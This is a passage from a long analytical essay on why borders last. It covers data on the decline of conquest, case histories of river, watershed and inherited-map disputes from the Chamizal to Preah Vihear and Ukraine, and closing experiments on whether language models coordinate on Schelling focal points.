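Borders may also last because states have stopped accepting conquest. *The Territorial Integrity Norm* (Zacher 2001) argues that governments came to reject the use of force to change borders, and that this explains why such changes declined markedly in the second half of the twentieth century. *Territorial Integrity as an Etiquette of Thieves* (Goettlich 2025) reproduces Zacher's counts, and the last two columns of the table are derived from them.

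| Period | Territorial conflicts | Conflicts that redistributed land | Share | Redistributions per decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1648–1712 | 19 | 15 | 79% | 2.3 |
| 1713–1814 | 30 | 24 | 80% | 2.4 |
| 1815–1917 | 25 | 20 | 80% | 1.9 |
| 1918–1945 | 18 | 16 | 89% | 5.7 |
| 1946–2000 | 40 | 12 | 30% | 2.2 |

The share of conflicts that redistributed land fell sharply after 1945, but the number of such conflicts per decade returned to roughly its level before the First World War. Each border was still safer, because the world had many more states. *The Ripple Effects of the Illegitimacy of War* (O'Mahoney, 2024) cites Boaz Atzili's counts of conquests of a state's homeland. Relative to the number of states, these were much rarer in 1951–2000 than in any of the three earlier periods he examined, and only one took place between 1974 and 2000.

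The fall in the share depends heavily on which conflicts researchers include. Zacher put it at 27 per cent for 1951–2000, compared with 67 to 90 per cent in earlier half-centuries. The political scientist Dan Altman applied consistent rules to the cases and got 59 per cent for the same period. If a dataset includes a larger share of the failed attempts from recent decades than from earlier ones, conquest will seem to have become less successful even if nothing has changed. Altman's figure still shows a decline, but a norm could explain it without having had a dramatic effect.

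Altman (2020) argued in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* that conquest had changed more than it had declined. Before 1945, a state that wanted territory often started a war and then tried to occupy a large area. After 1945, states more often seized a small area and tried to avoid a war, a tactic known as a *fait accompli*. Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 is an example. Altman's earlier *By fait accompli, not coercion* counted 112 such seizures between 1918 and 2016.

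The targets of conquest attempts also changed. According to Altman's figures, the share aimed at unpopulated land rose from 28 per cent before 1980 to 60 per cent afterwards, and the share aimed at undefended land rose from 31 to 60 per cent. The share aimed at unpopulated land could have risen this much without any increase in the number of such attempts. If attempts on populated land fell from 72 to 19 while those on unpopulated land stayed at 28, the unpopulated share would rise from 28 to 60 per cent. Altman found that small seizures of this sort had not declined, and he inferred that states had become more reluctant to risk war, rather than more respectful of borders.

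Newer data support the same description. Altman's book *Taking Territory* covers 175 conquest attempts between 1918 and 2024, according to the Dickey Center's notice of its publication, *Dan Altman* (2026). Large conquests became less common, but small seizures continued, and some of them started wars because the attacker had misjudged the response.

Altman and Lee (2022), in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, found that neither the material nor the ethnic value of the land could explain most escalations since 1945. They suggest that officers often want to be seen taking territory because it helps their careers. Ethnic politics may still explain where a government makes a claim, as it did in Africa, even if an officer's ambition explains when soldiers seize the land.

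The choice of empty targets also fits the idea that daily life helps to protect borders, since taking an uninhabited hill closes no schools and cuts off no market town. But such a hill also has few defenders and no civilians who might be killed, so seizing it is less likely to start a war. Altman's figures cannot distinguish between these explanations, but they do show that a border can survive in general while one neighbour takes small pieces of land along it, as the families in *Parable of the Dammed* did along their river.

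### Norms, power and the older line

Altman treats the change in conquest as a symptom of a wider decline in war between states. That decline might have many causes, including nuclear weapons, alliances and, as the CIRSD essay proposes, a tacit agreement among major powers to leave borders alone. A balance of power can explain peace between evenly matched neighbours, but it explains less well why strong states leave weak neighbours alone, unless a more powerful state protects the weak ones.

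O'Mahoney argues that Altman and Zacher both misidentify the norm. In his view, governments stopped accepting war as a legitimate way to settle disputes, and this affected what states say, what they seize and how others respond. Wars now rarely end in a peace treaty that transfers land. More than 70 per cent of wars between states before 1950 ended in a peace treaty, compared with 15 per cent of those since. Turkey invaded Cyprus in 1974 and took control of the north, but no state except Turkey recognises the republic later established there, so it cannot trade directly with the European Union.

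Non-recognition also affects which line stands out. If other governments accept a conquest, their maps show the new border and traders begin to adapt to it. If they refuse, the old border stays on their maps and a settlement can still use it. O'Mahoney cites a finding that states later reversed almost all the unrecognised transfers of territory made between 1929 and 1949, returning to the pre-war borders. The Second World War caused much of this reversal, so it is weak evidence that non-recognition alone can undo a conquest, but it does suggest that peacemakers found the pre-war lines easy to return to.

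Before 1919, fewer than 5 per cent of peace accords returned the sides to their earlier borders after one of them had captured land. After 1970, more than 90 per cent did. The side that had advanced could propose the front line as the new border, and Schelling listed the front line among the obvious stopping places. A norm against conquest would explain why negotiators rejected it, and the earlier border gave them a specific alternative.

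Focal points and the norm against conquest therefore explain different things. Focal points cannot explain why large conquests declined after 1945, because rivers and provincial boundaries did not become more conspicuous then. The norm applies equally to every border, so it cannot explain why African governments disputed river borders less often, or why Carter and Goemans found fewer disputes where borders followed old lines.

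The norm may not last. In *The Return of Conquest?*, the political scientist Tanisha Fazal says the American president Woodrow Wilson helped establish it after the First World War, and warns that Russia's war in Ukraine could encourage other states to conquer their neighbours. The norm has had some effect even in this war, since Russia justified its annexations with referendums rather than a right of conquest. O'Mahoney notes that almost no other governments recognised the republics Russia had sponsored in Donetsk and Luhansk.

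Goettlich doubts that the rule was new after the world wars. He finds that European states took no territory from one another's formally established colonies between 1815 and 1914. By the political scientist Kalevi Holsti's count, none of the 18 wars among European powers in that period were about colonial competition, compared with 4 of 29 in the century before. Britain and Russia came close to war over Panjdeh in Central Asia in 1885, as did Britain and France over Fashoda on the Nile in 1898, but neither crisis led to war. Each empire also had reason to fear a wider war, so the rule may not be the only reason they left one another's colonies alone. Goettlich argues that the rule mattered because Europeans had agreed on the borders between their colonies and lacked the nationalist reasons for changing them that they had in Europe.

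The empires honoured these borders while conquering the people on either side of them. Goettlich calls this an "etiquette of thieves". Europeans applied the law of nations to states they considered civilised, and the philosopher John Stuart Mill held that no conduct towards a "barbarous people" could violate it. A colonial border could thus remain secure for decades while protecting only the claims of the governments that drew it.

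## Case histories of rivers, watersheds and inherited lines

African governments have disputed their borders less often along rivers and watersheds than elsewhere. But two governments can agree that a river is their border and still disagree about which land lies on each side of it. The same can happen with a mountain range or an old provincial boundary, because a line that looks obvious on a map could be drawn in several places on the ground. Such disputes arose on the Rio Grande, in the Andes, around a temple between Thailand and Cambodia, and between Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan. In Ukraine, negotiators have been arguing over two obvious lines.

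### The Rio Grande

A border on a river can follow at least three lines. It may follow one bank, as on the lower San Juan, where an 1858 treaty left the water to Nicaragua and put the border on Costa Rica's bank. It may also follow the median line, which runs halfway between the banks, or the thalweg, which runs along the deepest channel. If a river is 200 metres wide and its deepest channel runs 40 metres from the northern bank, the northern country gets 100 metres of water under the median rule and 40 under the thalweg rule. A border on one bank would give that country all 200 metres or none. These differences are too small to see on a map of the continent, but they can determine who owns an island or controls the shipping channel.

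The United States and Mexico combined two of these rules in the treaty that ended their war in 1848. The border ran up the middle of the Rio Grande, or along the deepest channel where the river had more than one. In 1852 two commissioners, William Emory and José Salazar, surveyed the river between El Paso, Texas, and what is now Ciudad Juárez, Mexico, but the river then began to move south.

Lawyers had long distinguished between slow and sudden changes in a river's course, and the United States and Mexico wrote the distinction into a convention in 1884. If the river shifts slowly, wearing away one bank and building up the other, the border moves with it. Both countries therefore stay on the water, and neither has to work out where a vanished bank used to be. If the river suddenly leaves its bed for a new one, the border stays in the old bed, even if that runs dry, so a flood doesn't move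 people into another country.

Under the same convention, deflecting the current with piers or other obstructions would not move the border. The couple in *Parable of the Dammed* would therefore have gained nothing legally by dropping stones into their river, although their neighbours would still have had to prove that the stones had moved the river.

By the 1890s the river's move south had left a tract called the Chamizal on the American side. *Chamizal arbitration award*, a comment in a law journal of the time, put its area at about 600 acres and reported that some 6,000 of El Paso's 40,000 inhabitants lived there. Mexico claimed the tract in 1894. The boundary commission's two members, one from each country, could not agree whether the river had moved slowly or suddenly.

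In 1910 the two governments added a third member to the panel, the Canadian lawyer Eugene Lafleur, and asked it to decide who owned the tract. The National Park Service's text of the *1910 Chamizal Arbitration Treaty* places the tract between three channels of the same river: its channel at the time, one it had abandoned in 1901, and the one that Emory and Salazar had surveyed.

Lafleur and the American commissioner, Anson Mills, rejected Mexico's argument that the early treaties had fixed the border permanently where the surveyors found the river. The panel also rejected the American argument that the United States had acquired the land by holding it for so long. Lafleur then joined the Mexican commissioner, Fernando Beltrán y Puga, in finding that the river had moved slowly until 1864, when floods tore away its southern bank too fast for the change to count as gradual. They therefore awarded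 the land formed before the floods to the United States and the rest to Mexico, with the border along the middle of the 1864 channel.

No reliable map showed where that channel had been. In a dissent that the U.S. State Department published, Mills called the award vague and impossible to carry out. The department's papers also include an American protest that the treaties recognised only slow erosion and a jump to a new bed, and that neither country had asked the panel to divide the tract. The protest had some merit, because in 1864 the river had moved fast without leaving its bed, and the 1884 convention had no clear rule for that. The United States refused to carry out the award, and the dispute went on for another half-century.

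The United States and Mexico settled the Chamizal dispute in 1963. In the convention, reproduced in the National Park Service's *The Chamizal Convention*, they agreed to give effect to the 1911 award. They settled on an amount of land and moved the river to match, without trying to locate the 1864 channel. The United States gave up about 630 acres and received about 193 acres of Mexican land north of the river, so Mexico gained roughly 437 acres net. Engineers built a concrete channel through El Paso and Ciudad Juárez, with the border down its middle. More than 5,000 people in El Paso had to leave their homes.

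A row of markers through El Paso would have divided the same land without moving any water. Both governments paid for the channel, which suggests they valued a border that anyone could see, although the channel also helped to control floods. Politics, not geography, explains why they settled when they did. President Kennedy wanted better relations with Latin America during the Cold War, and the land was worth far less to the United States than to the people who lived there. In 1970 the two countries agreed on a general rule for the river border, which now follows the middle of the channel that carries the normal flow, or of the widest one if there are several. They also set procedures for returning the river to its place after it moves.

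### Peaks and waters in the Andes

In 1881 Argentina and Chile agreed that their border would run down the Andes as far south as latitude 52, over the highest summits that divide the waters. In the north, the highest summits mostly do divide the waters between the Atlantic and the Pacific. Further south, glaciers cut deep gaps through the range. Some rivers there rise on the plains east of the highest peaks and flow west through the mountains to the Pacific, so the peaks and the continental divide can be about a hundred kilometres apart.

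Each government chose the half of the phrase that gave it more land. According to the lawyer Dapo Akande's summary of the case, Argentina argued for a border along the highest summits and Chile for one along the watershed between the two oceans. The Chilean line ran further east than the Argentine one.

Both readings had some support in the text. The Argentine Republic's *Report Presented To The Britannic Tribunal* (1900) argued that the border had to stay on the main chain, along the highest crests "that may divide the waters". On this reading, the mention of water only helps to choose among the crests, so a river that cuts through the chain makes no difference. On the Chilean reading, water defines the line, so a summit with Pacific-bound rivers on both sides does not count as dividing the waters, however high it is.

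The two sides even disagreed about what the dispute was. In the second part of its case, the Argentine Republic complained that Chile's expert was asking the arbitrator an abstract question, whether the border followed the summits or the divide, when the treaties allowed only for differences over where to put particular landmarks. Chile (1901) replied that the landmarks depended on the meaning of the treaties, which the two governments read differently. Chile was surely right on this point, because no surveyor could place a landmark without first knowing which of the two lines it was meant to mark.

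A watershed can also move. In some places the divide in Patagonia was only a low bank of gravel left by a glacier. In 1898 the Argentine expert, Francisco Moreno, had workers dig a short channel that turned the Fénix river, then flowing towards the Pacific, back towards the Atlantic. He wanted to show that a few men with shovels could shift the line Chile relied on.

The two countries were by then buying warships to counter each other. They submitted the dispute to the British government under an 1896 agreement. The tribunal included Thomas Holdich, the surveyor who had warned in 1899 against treaties that failed to choose between a watershed and the highest ridge. He travelled through the disputed valleys early in 1902. The tribunal concluded that the two lines were often impossible to reconcile and that neither fully matched what the governments had intended, so it looked for a line between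 the two claims.

King Edward VII issued the award on 20 November 1902, and the United Nations' *The Cordillera of the Andes Boundary Case* (1902) reprints it. It divided about 94,000 square kilometres, giving some 54,000 to Chile and 40,000 to Argentina. The border followed high peaks in some places and local watersheds in others, and it cut across several large lakes. The award also took settlement into account. Welsh colonists in the Sixteenth of October valley, whose river flows to the Pacific, told Holdich that they wished to stay with Argentina, and the award kept them in Argentina.

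The 1881 negotiators had combined two prominent features, apparently without knowing that they diverged in the south. On maps of the time, the two probably looked like the unique line required by Schelling's theory. Their ignorance may even have made the treaty easier to sign, since neither government could tell how much land it would lose under that phrase. Once explorers had mapped the area, each government had a respectable argument for its own line and a reason to think that giving way would look weak.

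Two later tribunals had to interpret the award. In one section, it ran the border up a river called the Encuentro to a source on a particular peak, but the main river turned out not to rise there. The Court of Arbitration's *Argentine Chile Frontier Case* (1966) divided the disputed land. Further south, the two countries disagreed about the line between boundary post 62 and Mount Fitzroy, where the award relied on a local watershed in country that nobody had properly explored. The Court of Arbitration's *Decision of 21 october 1994* (1994), issued 92 years after the award, adopted Argentina's version of the line.

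These later disputes concerned hundreds of square kilometres instead of tens of thousands, and they ended in court. The line set by the 1902 award therefore largely worked as a border, although it followed neither of the lines that had seemed obvious.

### The temple of Preah Vihear

The temple of Preah Vihear stands on a promontory of the Dangrek mountains, at the edge of a cliff above the Cambodian plain. Visitors can walk up to it fairly easily from the Thai side. In 1904 France, which ruled Cambodia, and Siam, now Thailand, agreed that the border in this part of the range would follow the watershed. A joint commission was to determine its exact course.

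Siam lacked the equipment to make the maps, so it asked French officers to make them. According to the International Court of Justice's summary of the case, they finished in 1907, and the Siamese government received the maps the next year. The sheet for the Dangrek range showed the temple in Cambodia. Thailand later argued that the true watershed ran along the cliff edge, which would put the temple in Thailand, and that the joint commission had never approved the map.

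After France left Cambodia in the 1950s, Thai forces occupied the temple of Preah Vihear. Cambodia took the dispute to the International Court of Justice and won by nine votes to three in *Case concerning the Temple of Preah Vihear* (1962). The majority inferred from Siam's conduct that it had accepted a French map placing the temple in Cambodia, and did not decide where the watershed ran. Siamese officials had received the map in 1908 without objecting, and the interior minister, Prince Damrong, had thanked the French and asked for fifteen more copies. When Damrong visited the temple in 1930, a French official received him there under the French flag. A Thai survey in 1934–35 revealed the difference between the map and the watershed, but Thailand went on publishing maps that put the temple in Cambodia and did not complain about the temple in later border talks with France.

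The majority held that this acceptance had made the map part of the treaty settlement, and then had to choose between the map and the treaty's words. They chose the map, reasoning that governments fix a border because they want it to be stable and final, which it can't be if anyone can reopen it by measuring the watershed again.

The judgment provides a clear example of a line that became a border through conduct. Nothing in the landscape singled out the line on the French map, and the treaty named a different one. But a government's silence is uncertain evidence of what it expects. Siam had lost territory to France several times and may have kept quiet because it was weak. Percy Spender, one of the dissenting judges, denied that Siam's conduct amounted to acceptance.

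Thailand withdrew from the temple in 1962 but built a fence close around it and kept the rest of the promontory. Soldiers fought there between 2008 and 2011, after UNESCO listed the temple as a World Heritage Site at Cambodia's request. Cambodia went back to the International Court of Justice, which held in *Request for Interpretation of the Judgment of 15 June 1962* (2013) that the whole promontory was Cambodian. The Court did not rule on the rest of the line on the French map, which continues along the range past other temples and hills that both countries claim.

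In May 2025 a Cambodian soldier died in a clash near the point where Cambodia, Thailand and Laos meet. In July Cambodia and Thailand fought heavily for five days, around Preah Vihear and at several other places along their border, before agreeing to a ceasefire in Malaysia. Fighting resumed in December and lasted almost three weeks, until their defence ministers signed another ceasefire on the 27th. The two rounds killed more than a hundred people and drove hundreds of thousands from their homes.

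The conflicting maps created a dispute over territory, but both governments had lived with them for decades, so the maps don't explain why fighting broke out in 2025. A quarrel between leading political families in the two countries and nationalist feeling on both sides probably influenced the timing more.

Cambodia and Thailand still use different maps of their border. Cambodia relies on the French series, at a scale of 1:200,000, where a line one millimetre thick covers 200 metres of ground. Thailand uses its own map at 1:50,000, where the same line covers 50 metres. The extra detail doesn't help if the other side never agreed to the line. *Cambodian Minister Urges Thailand to Honour Ceasefire Joint Statement* (2026), from Cambodia's state news agency, Agence Kampuchea Presse, quotes the information minister's complaint that Thai troops were using the Thai map to justify staying on Cambodian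 land. By the minister's count, more than 20,000 Cambodians still could not go home in August 2026.

The ceasefire has added another line to the dispute. In late August a Thai general, Prapas Sonjaidee, said that troops should stay in the positions agreed on 27 December. The Cambodian minister answered that a ceasefire is not a boundary treaty and cannot move a border (Agence Kampuchea Presse, *Information Minister*, 2026). Both may be right, because soldiers can hold the same positions for years without their governments accepting them as a border. The joint commission responsible for marking the border could test the competing claims on the ground. But in June, Cambodia's border secretariat complained that Thailand had repeatedly postponed the commission's meetings and had still not named its members (Agence Kampuchea Presse, *Cambodia Urges Thailand to Resume Joint Border Demarcation Work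 Through JBC Mechanism*, 2026). In September Cambodia was still calling for the work to resume.

### Soviet maps of different dates

The border between Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan was an administrative boundary inside the Soviet Union until 1991. Moscow drew it in the 1920s and later altered it several times. Such changes were common. Goble (2026), in *Uncertain Precedents for Redrawing Russian–Ukrainian Border in Post-Soviet Space*, counts ninety transfers of land between Soviet republics from 1921 to 1980 that were large enough for the central government to record in its gazettes, and many smaller ones. Soviet officials had little need to settle on a single final map while one government ruled both sides.

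Independence made the differences between records of the Tajik-Kyrgyz boundary matter. The rule that new states inherit their administrative boundaries does not help much if those boundaries had several versions. Tajikistan preferred the maps of 1924–27, while Kyrgyzstan insisted on documents from 1955–59, according to the Eurasian Research Institute.

The choice of which year's maps to use mattered most around Vorukh, a Tajik community of tens of thousands of people surrounded by Kyrgyz territory. Tajik officials said the maps of the 1920s joined Vorukh to the rest of Tajikistan, whereas later documents showed it as an enclave. Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Territorial Disputes no Longer Threaten Peace and Stability in Central Asia* notes that people there had also fought over land and water under Soviet rule, in 1974, 1982 and 1989. The maps did not create those quarrels, but after 1991 a dispute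 over a farmer's fence or a village's canal could become a dispute over national territory, and armed border guards took part.

Talks began in 2002. By 2011 the two governments had agreed on only 520 kilometres of a border that The Times of Central Asia puts at 1,006 kilometres. (Other reports give lengths as short as 970 kilometres.) Fighting in 2021 and 2022 killed well over a hundred people, and both countries began to buy more weapons. Yet within about three years of the 2022 fighting, they had settled the rest of the border.

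Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan settled their border partly by agreeing on which year's documents to use. Kamchybek Tashiyev, the security chief who led the Kyrgyz side, said that Tajikistan had accepted documents from 1991 in place of maps from the 1920s. That year stands out because the administrative boundary then became an international one, and because neither side's preferred maps date from it. It still suited Kyrgyzstan better than the 1920s.

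The negotiators then departed from the old line where it no longer fitted how people lived. They exchanged disputed plots, made arrangements for roads and shared water, and kept Vorukh Tajik. They signed the final protocol on 21 February 2025, and the two presidents signed the treaty in Bishkek on 13 March. The Astana Times' *Kyrgyz Republic and Tajikistan Sign Historic Border Agreement* reports that they also reopened two border crossings.

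An agreed date was probably not enough by itself, since either government could have proposed 1991 at any time in the previous twenty years. Kyrgyzstan had already exchanged land with Uzbekistan around the Kempir-Abad reservoir, and the Tajik talks may have followed that example. An interviewee in Global Voices' *Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan reach border agreement enhancing Central Asian security* (2025) thought Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan had probably learned from it but admitted this was impossible to prove.

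*The Kyrgyzstan Tajikistan border agreement*, from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, gives a less comfortable reason. Local communities in Kyrgyzstan had blocked earlier land exchanges, but they could no longer do so once President Sadyr Japarov had concentrated power. In 2022 police arrested more than twenty opponents of the Kempir-Abad deal. The new border should protect people in the valleys from another war, but some residents of the exchanged plots had little say in whether to give them up.

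### Ukraine's provinces and the front line

In 2022 Russia declared that it had annexed four Ukrainian provinces, or oblasts, including Donetsk and Luhansk, which together make up the Donbas. Since then negotiators have had two obvious lines where they could propose that the armies stop: the oblast boundaries and the line of contact, where the armies face each other. Ukraine's internationally recognised border is a third prominent line, and the Ukrainian government still hopes to recover everything inside it.

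Oblast boundaries are exact and appear on every map of the country. Soviet officials drew the ones around Donetsk and Luhansk in the 1930s to administer mines, factories and farms, without considering whether an army could defend them. Goble observes that Russia and Ukraine have changed their regions less often since 1991 than Moscow did before, and that people have come to see the regions as more permanent.

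The line of contact is practical because neither army has to withdraw. But it moves, and drones have made a strip many kilometres wide too dangerous for either side to occupy properly. Governments can also disagree about it afterwards. The Minsk agreement of February 2015 required Ukrainian forces to pull their heavy weapons back from the actual front, and Russian-backed forces to pull theirs back from a line the parties had agreed on the previous September. The separatists claimed Debaltseve, a town between the two lines, and captured it within days.

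The negotiations of 2025 alternated between these lines. In August, after meeting Donald Trump in Alaska, Vladimir Putin reportedly wanted the rest of Donetsk in return for freezing the front further south. In October Trump said both armies should stop where they were. An American draft in November used both lines. Ukraine would leave the part of Donetsk it still held, and the front would become the dividing line in Kherson and Zaporizhzhia provinces.

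To accept an oblast boundary, Ukraine would have to give up fortified cities for open country that is much harder to defend. It would need to be confident that Russia would stop there, as East would in the example of the 100-kilometre strip, where West demands land up to an old border. The western edge of Donetsk is a famous line, but it provides less reassurance than it might because Russia also claims the whole of Kherson and Zaporizhzhia. The New Voice of Ukraine's *U.S. demands Ukraine withdraw forces from Donbas, offers no concessions* (2026) reports that a source in the Ukrainian government complained of the risk that Russia would keep advancing when the United States pressed Ukraine in October 2026 to leave both Donbas provinces.

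American negotiators also looked for ways to avoid choosing between the lines. Later that month, Volodymyr Zelensky told reporters that they had proposed demilitarised zones in the Donbas and on the Kinburn Spit, on the Black Sea coast (The New Voice of Ukraine, *U.S. proposed demilitarized zones in Donbas and on Kinburn Spit*, 2026). Like the frontier zones that many rulers once accepted, such an area could keep armies apart without an agreed line through the middle. Someone would still have to police it, and the two governments would have to agree on its outer limits.

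The New Voice of Ukraine's *U.S. envoys propose redrawing Ukrainian oblast lines* (2026) describes a proposal that *The Economist* reported in November. American envoys suggested redrawing Donetsk and Luhansk on official maps so that they ended roughly at the front. Putin could then announce that Russia controlled both provinces, while Ukraine kept its cities. The envoys seem to have hoped that Putin would settle for the name of a province without all of its land, much as Milosevic had wanted 49 per cent of the territory at the Bosnian talks badly enough to accept swamps.

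If negotiators redrew the Donetsk and Luhansk borders to match the front, the new boundary would keep the old name, but it would no longer be a precedent and would be no easier to defend in argument than the front itself. Ukraine had more immediate objections. A source close to its delegation said that Ukraine would never recognise Russian control of occupied land, "neither de facto nor de jure", according to Meduza's *Ukraine rejects U.S. proposal to redraw Donetsk and Luhansk borders* (2026).

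Russian, Ukrainian and American delegations met in Abu Dhabi on 10 and 11 November, their first three-way talks since February. They agreed on a large prisoner exchange but made no progress on territory. The United States has also asked whether Ukraine would leave the Donbas in return for NATO membership. Sunny K S (2026) points out in *US Floats Donbas-for-NATO Deal* that such a deal would cross one of Russia's own red lines.

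At the end of November Zelensky repeated that Ukraine was ready to stop fighting along the current positions. The offer does not include recognising Russia's annexations (Meanwhile in Ukraine, *Ukraine Is Ready for a Front-Line Ceasefire. What Stands in the Way?*, 2026), so the front would be a ceasefire line rather than a border. Zelensky warned that Russia would lose a million troops taking the further 6,000 square kilometres it wanted (Zoria, *Ukraine's president is ready to freeze the war where it stands*, 2026), though Ukraine has an obvious interest in giving a high figure. On 7 December the Kremlin's spokesman said there were no plans for another round of three-way talks before the end of the year (Xinhua, *No Russia-U.S.-Ukraine talks by year-end*, 2026).

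Each side therefore prefers the prominent line that leaves it with more land, much as the commanders on the strip might disagree over whether to choose a river or a midpoint. But the deadlock may have less to do with choosing a line than with whether both sides want to stop fighting. As in Korea, a landmark can help only once both want to stop. If Russia's leaders expect to take the rest of Donetsk by force with losses they will accept, they have little reason to accept the front. Whichever line the diplomats choose, Ukrainians in the land Russia already holds will probably remain under its rule.

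### What the disputes add to the statistics

A researcher who codes borders by the kilometre would record the Chamizal as a disputed stretch of river. That entry wouldn't show that both governments accepted the river as their border throughout and disagreed about how fast it had moved in 1864. The treaties, pleadings and judgments show what officials thought they had agreed to and when they discovered that they hadn't. Several of these disputes arose because one line had two descriptions, such as peaks and waters, or a text and a map. Negotiators often add a second description to make a border more certain, but they should also state which one prevails if the two conflict.

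The five cases can't show how often such trouble occurs, because all of them are well known for having gone wrong. If a thousand treaties had defined a border by both a mountain range and a watershed, and only one had led to a dispute, the Andes case would look the same. A fair test would need borders with similarly ambiguous wording that nobody disputed, and those leave few records.

We cannot tell from these cases how much a landmark contributed, because several causes were at work in each. The Chamizal settlement involved a river, but the US president also wanted friends in Latin America. Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan had an agreed date, two recent rounds of fighting and a Kyrgyz government that could overrule its villages.

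## Experiments on focal points with language models

Several research groups have given puzzles like Schelling's to large language models, which are AI systems trained on enormous amounts of text to write replies. Companies use such systems in hiring, pricing and trading, where the result can depend on what another firm's system does. The experiments test whether two models choose the same answer, and some also test whether people choose it too.

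### Matching a copy and matching another model

Ballestero and colleagues asked 16 models the same twelve open questions they had asked human participants, such as naming a city, a car maker or a month. The models came from seven developers and included Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, o4-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3. Each model answered every question 50 times under each of the three instructions in the table, with no memory of its other answers, so the researchers could compare its answers with those of its own copies and of other models. The table shows how often two players gave the same answer.

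| Instruction | Two people | Two copies of one model | All pairs of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 14% | 58% | 36% |
| Match the other player | 31% | 72% | 52% |
| Differ from the other player | 4% | 27% | 8% |

Copies of a model have an advantage at matching each other, even when neither predicts the other's answer. Suppose one model answers "Paris" 80 per cent of the time and "Tokyo" 20 per cent. Two copies of it match 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 per cent of the time. A second model with the percentages reversed matches its own copies just as often, but the two models match each other only 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32 per cent of the time. A high match rate between copies is therefore weak evidence that two companies' systems would agree.

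The same similarity is a handicap when the players have to give different answers. Two players who each pick a month at random, for example, will choose the same one only one time in twelve. Copies of Gemma 3 27B, a small Google model, agreed 93 per cent of the time when they were supposed to differ, slightly more than when they were supposed to match.

Most models could have done better, because they had plenty of answers available but did not vary them enough without a procedure that made them do so. When the researchers had each model write out up to 100 valid answers and then choose one at random, copies agreed only 12 per cent of the time. When one copy used this method and the other answered in the usual way, they agreed 4 per cent of the time, as rarely as people did.

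Habit explains only part of the matching. When asked for any positive number, the models mostly answered 7 or 42, and only 6 per cent of their answers were 1. When they had to match, 79 per cent of their answers were 1. They seem to have picked a number that a simple rule would single out, which Mehta and her co-authors called Schelling salience. However, three of the models, including Claude 4 Sonnet, matched their copies less often when they were asked to match than when they simply answered.

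Telling a model that it faced an exact copy of itself made it write more about the other player's identity but barely improved its results. Matching rose by 1.7 percentage points, and when copies had to choose differently, agreement fell by 2 points. Similarity between copies seems to matter much more than whether they know about it.

Models and people may converge on different answers. When the task was to match answers, 47 per cent of the human participants named Ford as the car maker and 23 per cent named Toyota, while 98 per cent of the models' answers were Toyota. At those rates, two people would match about 30 per cent of the time, two models about 96 per cent, and a person and a model only about 23 per cent. All the human participants lived in the United States, which may explain their preference for Ford. On other questions, people and models had the same favourite, such as blue,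 pizza and the rose.

An informal test on the forum LessWrong, *Can LLMs Coordinate?*, paired only models from different companies. GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Grok-4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 each answered 75 prompts and earned a point for every other model that gave exactly the same answer. GPT-5 did best, averaging 1.84 points out of a possible 4 per prompt. Across all five models, pairs matched about 43 per cent of the time. All five answered "pond" when asked for a minor lake, but they did not all agree on an island or a moon. The author chose the prompts without much care, so the exact rate means little, but it is broadly similar to the 52 per cent that Ballestero and colleagues found.

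### Saturday night in Nottingham

Aharon and colleagues gave more than 20 models the quizzes that Bardsley's team used in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Their main analysis covers versions of Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen with about 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and two models that OpenAI released for anyone to run, GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B. The table gives the adjusted coordination index for the questions where players had to match. Blind guessing scores about 1 on this index. The scores for models measure agreement within one family.

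| Quiz and prompt | People | Llama models | Qwen models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, plain prompt | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Amsterdam, cultural prompt | – | 2.59 | 2.80 |
| Nottingham, plain prompt | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |
| Nottingham, cultural prompt | – | 2.66 | 2.31 |

Models from the same family matched each other's answers about as well as people did, or better. When the researchers pooled the Llama, Qwen and GPT-oss models, people clearly did better on the Nottingham questions. Models in a family share a developer and probably much of their training data, so they are more like copies of one model than independent players.

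Some of the models' failures are easy to understand. One Nottingham question listed Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening. People who had to match answers overwhelmingly chose Saturday night, while the models split between two options. Another question listed the years 1978 to 1981 and 2000. Most people chose 2000, but many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number in the list. A stranger is unlikely to notice that, and even less likely to expect anyone else to notice it.

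The models often preferred an option in the middle of the list or central in some other way. People used a wider range of cues, including whether an option was the odd one out, the largest or the smallest. Longer reasoning did not help. GPT-oss has an adjustable reasoning setting, and at the highest level it often wrote an elaborate argument and then chose the first option in a list that the researchers had shuffled. In other cases it considered too much. For example, it chose 1978 because Nottingham's football club won the league that year, and red because the club plays in red.

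Models agreed more when the researchers asked them to consider culture. The instruction also told the model that it was from Nottingham and that its partner was a human from Nottingham, so part of the gain may have come from knowing who the partner was. On the question about days and times, nearly all the models chose Saturday night when given this instruction.

Agreement among models is a poor measure of their agreement with people. When one question listed Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, people favoured Florida. Models given a different instruction, to choose the option least like the others, almost always chose Ontario, the only Canadian province. They scored about as high as people had, but a person who chose Florida and a model that chose Ontario would both score nothing if paired with each other.

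The researchers also combined people and GPT-oss-120B into one group. On the matching questions, adding the model lowered the adjusted index by 0.54 in Amsterdam and by 0.87 in Nottingham. The cultural prompt reduced those losses to 0.09 and 0.49. The people had answered the quiz years earlier without knowing they might face a machine, and they might have chosen differently if they had known.

Aharon and colleagues also gave models maps of real places where hikers had gone missing and asked them to predict where searchers would find each hiker. Prompts about landmarks and human movement helped only when the hiker had ended up near something distinctive, such as a trail junction or a small lake. In the 36 such cases that GPT-5.5 identified, the best prompt cut the average error from 2,580 to 2,410 metres. The hikers were not trying to match the model's guess, so the task tests whether a model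 can predict where people go, and only indirectly whether it could meet them there.

### Dividing discs with a person

Aharon and colleagues also tested models on a version of the nine-by-nine disc game in which two players each decide which of them should get each disc. If they agree, that player gets the disc's value. If they disagree, both lose 20 per cent of its value, whether both claimed the disc or each left it to the other. In the earlier experiments by Isoni and his co-authors, both players lost everything after a single clash.

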